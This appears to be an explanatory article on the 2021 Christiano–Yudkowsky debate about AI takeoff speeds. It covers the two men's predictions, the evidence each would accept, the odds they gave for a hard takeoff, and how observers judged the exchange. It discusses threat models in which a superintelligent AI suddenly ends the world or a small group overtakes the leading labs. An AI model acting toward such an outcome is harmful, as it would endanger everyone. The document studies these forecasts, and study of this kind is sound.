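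Yudkowsky also asked whether the prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure around the Sun that captures its energy) and not just that things felt crazy. Yudkowsky objected that the wording of the test allowed a four-year doubling to start in 2025 and finish in 2029. Christiano replied that important assumptions behind the prediction would have failed by then, and that he wouldn't have much confidence in it. This reply clarified that he expected a long period of growing investment first. No such catastrophe happened in 2025, though Yudkowsky had not predicted one.

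At 23:53 Christiano gave his "main update from this conversation", which was about Yudkowsky's opinions and did not change his own opinion of AI. He now understood that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earns a lot of money, because regulation and general sluggishness would get in the way, even if somebody could do so with a model that ends the world. When Yudkowsky added that the last system would also be the first to contain the core of generality, or the first to pass the threshold for a chain reaction, Christiano said he thought these models were "bonkers" and would love to bet on them.

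### Signs that each man said he would accept

On 21 September they tried a different approach, asking what would make each of them suspect that he was living in the other's world.

| Sign | Who named it | Whose view it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla gears up to build a factory that can copy itself, including its mining, chips and solar panels | Yudkowsky | Christiano's |
| Spending on a single AGI project passes $50 billion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, weakly |
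| Spending on AGI approaches $10 trillion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 |
| AI looks very smart but adds little value | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| The AI industry grows slowly | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| Performance breaks sharply away from its trend with model size | Christiano, after a suggestion by Cotra | Yudkowsky's |

The evidence on spending has so far favored Christiano. The industry has grown quickly, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending averaging about $180 billion each for 2026. That money isn't going to a single AGI project, but Yudkowsky's first threshold no longer looks remote.

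The sign about trends is less clear. Christiano said he would count a change in method that helped as much as a tenfold increase in model size on a task that ought to be valuable. The move to reasoning models comes close, by the estimate already mentioned. But he then said he might expect one innovation of that size on any important task anyway, as long as such innovations accounted for a minority of the progress.

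Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought GPT-3 did not really understand what was going on, and both expected this weakness to disappear before the end. Christiano expected larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, to be enough. Yudkowsky expected it to take a big architectural innovation, bigger than any between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

The continued success of transformers seems to favour Christiano on this prediction, but that depends on which changes count as large. When Christiano listed possible innovations for Yudkowsky to classify as large or small, several that Yudkowsky called large were already in use. Christiano concluded that by this standard the field was making more than one large change a year. Yudkowsky replied that a large change often brings only a minor improvement, and that he could not say in advance which one would matter. He acknowledged that this made the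 prediction hard to bet on.

### October and November 2021

Yudkowsky made a small, unprompted concession on 19 October, when he posted a graph of record results in AI and called it "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he made a much stronger claim for his own side, that EfficientZero might falsify Christiano's view.

Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn the claim after Gwern estimated a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, since he had first assumed a ten- to hundredfold gain. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and not evidence against Christiano.

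On 26 November Christiano said the story had turned out to be boring in three ways. The gain seemed close to the earlier trend, DeepMind had published similar results almost immediately, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about this measure beforehand. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano's view had predicted the outcome better. He admitted he had rushed to share exciting news without allowing for how authors present their results.

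He also restated his view that even in a world where progress is jerky, almost every week looks uneventful. Christiano should therefore win a few points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back more "once every year or two". That rate would mean roughly two to five surprises in the five years since. The Olympiad gold medals are the only candidate for which both men had given odds in advance.

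Yudkowsky also came to describe a less abrupt end during these exchanges. In September he had described everybody falling over dead within seconds. In November he described a missing piece that makes general intelligence start to work, perhaps so slowly at first that people have to keep pushing it along, until its gains accumulate quickly. The piece might look like a 20% improvement when published. He still thought a small group with a few million dollars might overtake the biggest laboratories, but hesitantly said this was no longer his most likely scenario, because so many recent results had needed huge amounts of computing.

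The two pictures are compatible, because a slow start can come before a sudden death. But the November version includes a period in which humans and AI make progress together, which is much closer to what Christiano describes. Yudkowsky had already accepted in September that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take a couple of years if it resembled the scaling up of AlphaGo. Cotra remarked that Christiano basically expected a couple of years too. They still differed on how much the earlier systems would have changed the world.

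Yudkowsky used an analogy to explain why investors might make little difference. Humans could not travel faster than cheetahs until they had accumulated enough intelligence to build machines. An investor who cared only about speed would have kept improving cheetahs until very late and ignored humans. Similarly, investors might pour money into narrow robots while the approach that leads to AGI looks unprofitable.

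Christiano agreed that one species winning so completely was more like Yudkowsky's account of AI than his own, but he thought Yudkowsky was comparing the wrong jobs. An early AGI might be a poor factory robot but extremely valuable for designing robots or doing AI research, and natural selection did not favour that kind of talent. He said he could sympathise with Yudkowsky's conclusion only by adding a second assumption, that either the AGI approach is already close to explosive self-improvement when it becomes useful, or the field is still very inefficient at that point.

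### The odds each would give

A commenter compared the participants' probabilities. Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30%, and Kokotajlo put it at 70%, or about 85% if hard takeoff is defined by the output test. Bensinger then explained why Yudkowsky would put the chance of a four-year doubling coming first at far less than 30%, and Yudkowsky replied, "Affirmed."

The explanation was that too many things have to go right:

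- AI capable of doubling output must be possible before the world ends.
- That AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years.
- Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years by some other route.
- Researchers must choose to develop the economically useful AI in time.
- Businesses must put it to use across much of the economy.
- Regulators must let them.

If each condition had an independent 80% chance, all six would hold about 26% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 53%. The conditions are not independent, since a world that invests heavily in AI is likely to satisfy several of them together, so multiplying the numbers makes a slow takeoff look less likely than it is. The list also shows that Yudkowsky could win on the test, through regulation alone for instance, without being right about sudden progress. (The questioner revised a guess at Yudkowsky's odds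 to 80% for a hard takeoff, 5% for a soft one and 15% for something else. Those figures are not Yudkowsky's own.)

Christiano has consistently given a fast takeoff a substantial probability. The later forum reply, almost certainly his, raised it to nearly even odds by the output test, which conceded a point about the test rather than the technology. Under the rule he had set beforehand, the 2025 Olympiad result should have moved him slightly further towards a hard takeoff.

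### How observers judged the exchange

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that Christiano convinced him not to give the comparison with chimpanzees too much weight. He was "sort of okay" with Yudkowsky's proposal to reason about how AI works instead of trading analogies, but thought that anyone who proposes this should stop bringing up chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky still did "quite a lot". This is a fair criticism, though Yudkowsky would say he uses evolution as evidence about which designs are possible, not merely as an analogy.

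Ngo pressed both sides. When Christiano called EfficientZero unsurprising because few people had worked on the problem, Ngo objected that DeepMind considered games like the ones EfficientZero played important on the way to AGI. He argued that if DeepMind had neglected an obvious improvement there, this was evidence against the idea that people work hard on whatever leads to AGI. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that DeepMind found this particular benchmark uninteresting. Ngo agreed with Christiano that isolated surprises would do little to refute Christiano's view.

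Other participants argued about how much the history of technology should count. Bensinger thought it should count for little, because the impact of an AGI prototype will depend on how intelligence works, regardless of how weak the first telescope or steam engine was. Ngo replied that people can at least learn from history how human effort produces progress and which mistakes forecasters tend to make. The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that about 24% of technologies show a large discontinuity. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5% before allowing for errors in his reasoning. He argued that AI has no obvious equivalent of the new physics behind nuclear weapons, that people have worked on it for 60 years, and that a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

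Many readers found the conversations hard to follow. One reader, who wrote a guide to the conversations, concluded that the participants often talked past each other and struggled to find predictions that would test their views. Another defended Christiano's occasional sharpness, arguing that Yudkowsky kept saying AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano but would not name a similar event to bet on.
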